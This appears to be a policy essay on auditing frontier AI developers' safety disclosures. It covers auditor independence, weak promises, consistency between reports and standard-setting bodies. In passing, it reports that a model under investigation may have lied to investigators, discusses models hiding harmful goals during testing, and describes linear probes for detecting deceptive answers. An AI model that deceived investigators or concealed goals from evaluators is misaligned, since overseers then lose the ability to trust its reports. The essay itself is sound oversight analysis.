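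### Who could do the work independently?

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of the effort involved. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits for its own models, The Next Web reports, and the work took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI therefore sponsored an investigation of itself and supplied the main tool for it.

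Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, complained that flawed tools were supplementing "completely inadequate human time". The cost was trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, so the shortage of qualified people looks like the greater obstacle. Using another developer's model to read the logs would remove one of the conflicts of interest, but the company under investigation might not want to give a competitor's model access to them.

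The experts also move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. Since working on the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves, and they don't make its conclusions wrong. They show how few people know this field well, which makes strict independence rules both more necessary and harder to follow.

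Several proposals aim to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. SB 813 directs the agency to consider whether an auditor manages conflicts of interest, and it bans fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move in either direction between the industry and auditing, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, with money from a common industry fund. Random assignment seems the strongest of these proposals, because auditors have much less reason to please a client that can't choose them, but it would require more good auditors than there are now.

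### Would an audit certify weak promises?

An auditor who checks only whether a company kept its promises will give good marks to one that promised very little. OpenAI, for example, could hardly fail an audit of its promise of "appropriate" safeguards. CSIS describes the measures that the regimes have in common as the "minimum common denominator" that everyone could accept. A favourable audit report might therefore make the public more confident than it should be.

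Financial auditing has the same problem. A clean audit opinion means that a company's accounts follow the rules, but investors often take it to mean that the business is sound. For AI, the auditor could give two separate opinions, one on whether the disclosures are accurate and complete and another on whether the safety measures are good enough. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to verify companies' claims and to judge their practices against regulations and industry best practice.

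This answers the objection only if auditors have a standard for "good enough", which most current rules do not provide. Until they do, the second opinion would depend heavily on who gave it. The first opinion would still be useful by itself, because readers are better off knowing that a weak promise is weak and that the developer's account of its tests is true.

### Claims that testing cannot verify

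Behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a harmful goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that has no such goal, so more tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart. They accept that behavioural tests work well for other claims, such as whether a model has a particular skill or treats different groups of people alike.

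They also propose examining models' internal workings. In one study they cite, researchers used *linear probes*, simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity, to detect deceptive answers in realistic scenarios. The probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones.

That is impressive, but it would not be enough to certify a model as honest. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 answers are deceptive. The probes would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 100 honest answers, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. An auditor could still use the flags to decide which answers to examine. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that such methods are not yet mature enough to solve the problem alone, and outside evaluators rarely get the access that probes require.

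They rate the gap between what the rules assume and what auditors can verify as worse under SB 53 than under the EU AI Act. This rating partly depends on reading SB 53 as demanding proof of safety. The law mainly requires developers to publish their approach and summarise their own assessments, so a developer can comply honestly by writing that it does not know whether its model has hidden goals.

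The objection weakens an audit of a model much more than it weakens an audit of disclosures. Nobody can confirm from test results that Astra has no hidden goals, but an auditor can confirm that OpenAI ran the tests it described, got the results it reported and gave every reader the same warnings. For instance, an auditor could check whether the AI Office also received Apollo Research's warning about how little its own Astra results proved. If a company claimed in any document to have shown that a model had no hidden goal, the auditor should report the claim as unsupported, even if the company made the same claim in every document.

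### Would companies simply disclose less?

A company that wants its documents to match can add information to the shorter ones or remove it from the longer ones. Removing it takes less work and gives critics and opposing lawyers less to use against the company.

Suppose a developer's records contain ten important findings about a model. The developer reports the same eight in its system card and its EU report, but only five of them in its internal-risk summary for California. An auditor who compared the documents would notice that the Californian summary omits three findings. The developer could remove that mismatch by cutting the other two documents to the same five findings, but regulators and the public would then know less.

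The audit would discourage this if it compared each document with the company's records:

before the cuts: 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 missing disclosures

after the cuts: 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 missing disclosures

A real auditor could not count this mechanically, because documents can legitimately differ in scope. The auditor should still base the result on the comparison with internal records, and use consistency between documents only to find places to look. The auditor could also ask companies to justify anything they deleted since the previous model's report, and ignore extra information that a company volunteered in only one document.

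Anthropic's proposals include a useful test for the public version. A reader should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all of the developer's information. Three identical documents would fail this test if they left out alarming findings. Companies could still keep dangerous technical details secret, as long as the omission did not make the model look safer than it was.

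Developers might also respond by keeping fewer records, which would be harder to prevent. Rules on what a company must record would help, such as a requirement to log every test it runs on a release candidate, including tests it stops early. Employees could report missing logs.

### Who should write the standards?

Accounting has separate bodies for setting reporting rules and overseeing auditors, two jobs that AI regulation tends to combine. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation, writes the rules companies follow in their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after scandals at companies including Enron, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules.

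Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They argue that this body could have public authority and still keep up with the private sector.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an earlier version of the California bill would have set up a state commission by July 2027 to develop standards for assessing AI models. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August. An even earlier version gave developers an incentive to take part by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless a victim who sued proved otherwise. The final law only makes an audit relevant to such a case. A developer therefore gains little legal protection by volunteering for an audit, and may create evidence that could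 be used against it.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed the removal of the commission but opposed the rest of the bill. BSA (2026) argues that auditing methods are still developing and that the state might adopt the wrong ones too early. It prefers to leave standards to international organisations, and notes that one joint committee has already published more than 20 on AI. It also objects that SB 813 does not require auditors to have experience, accreditation or validated methods, so a state designation could make a poor auditor look credible. The industry is not united, since OpenAI is a member of the alliance but supported the final laws.

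The complaint about qualifications is justified, but it is an argument for stricter criteria, which the state agency can still write. The argument about timing is weaker, because Illinois will require audits from January 2028 whether or not anyone has agreed on methods. Levi and colleagues explain that these audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for the safety of frontier models. If no independent body writes them, the first auditors and the companies that pay them will do so in practice.

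International standards would suit companies that sell the same model everywhere, and could make it easier to agree on a common report. But standards often take years to write, and companies supply many of the experts involved. California's law has a similar weakness, since its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies alongside safety experts. The company experts' knowledge is hard to replace, which is a good reason to let them advise but not to give them a majority of the votes.

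An independent body could start with rules for reporting, which would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong methods. It could require developers to report every test score with the model version, the date, the tools available to the model and whether its safeguards were on, and to label each change to a threshold as stricter, looser or neither. These rules would remain useful even if the tests changed completely, and developers could adopt them before the first Illinois audits. Levi and colleagues already suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. A developer could include its European and Californian reports in that trial to find conflicts between them before a regulator does.
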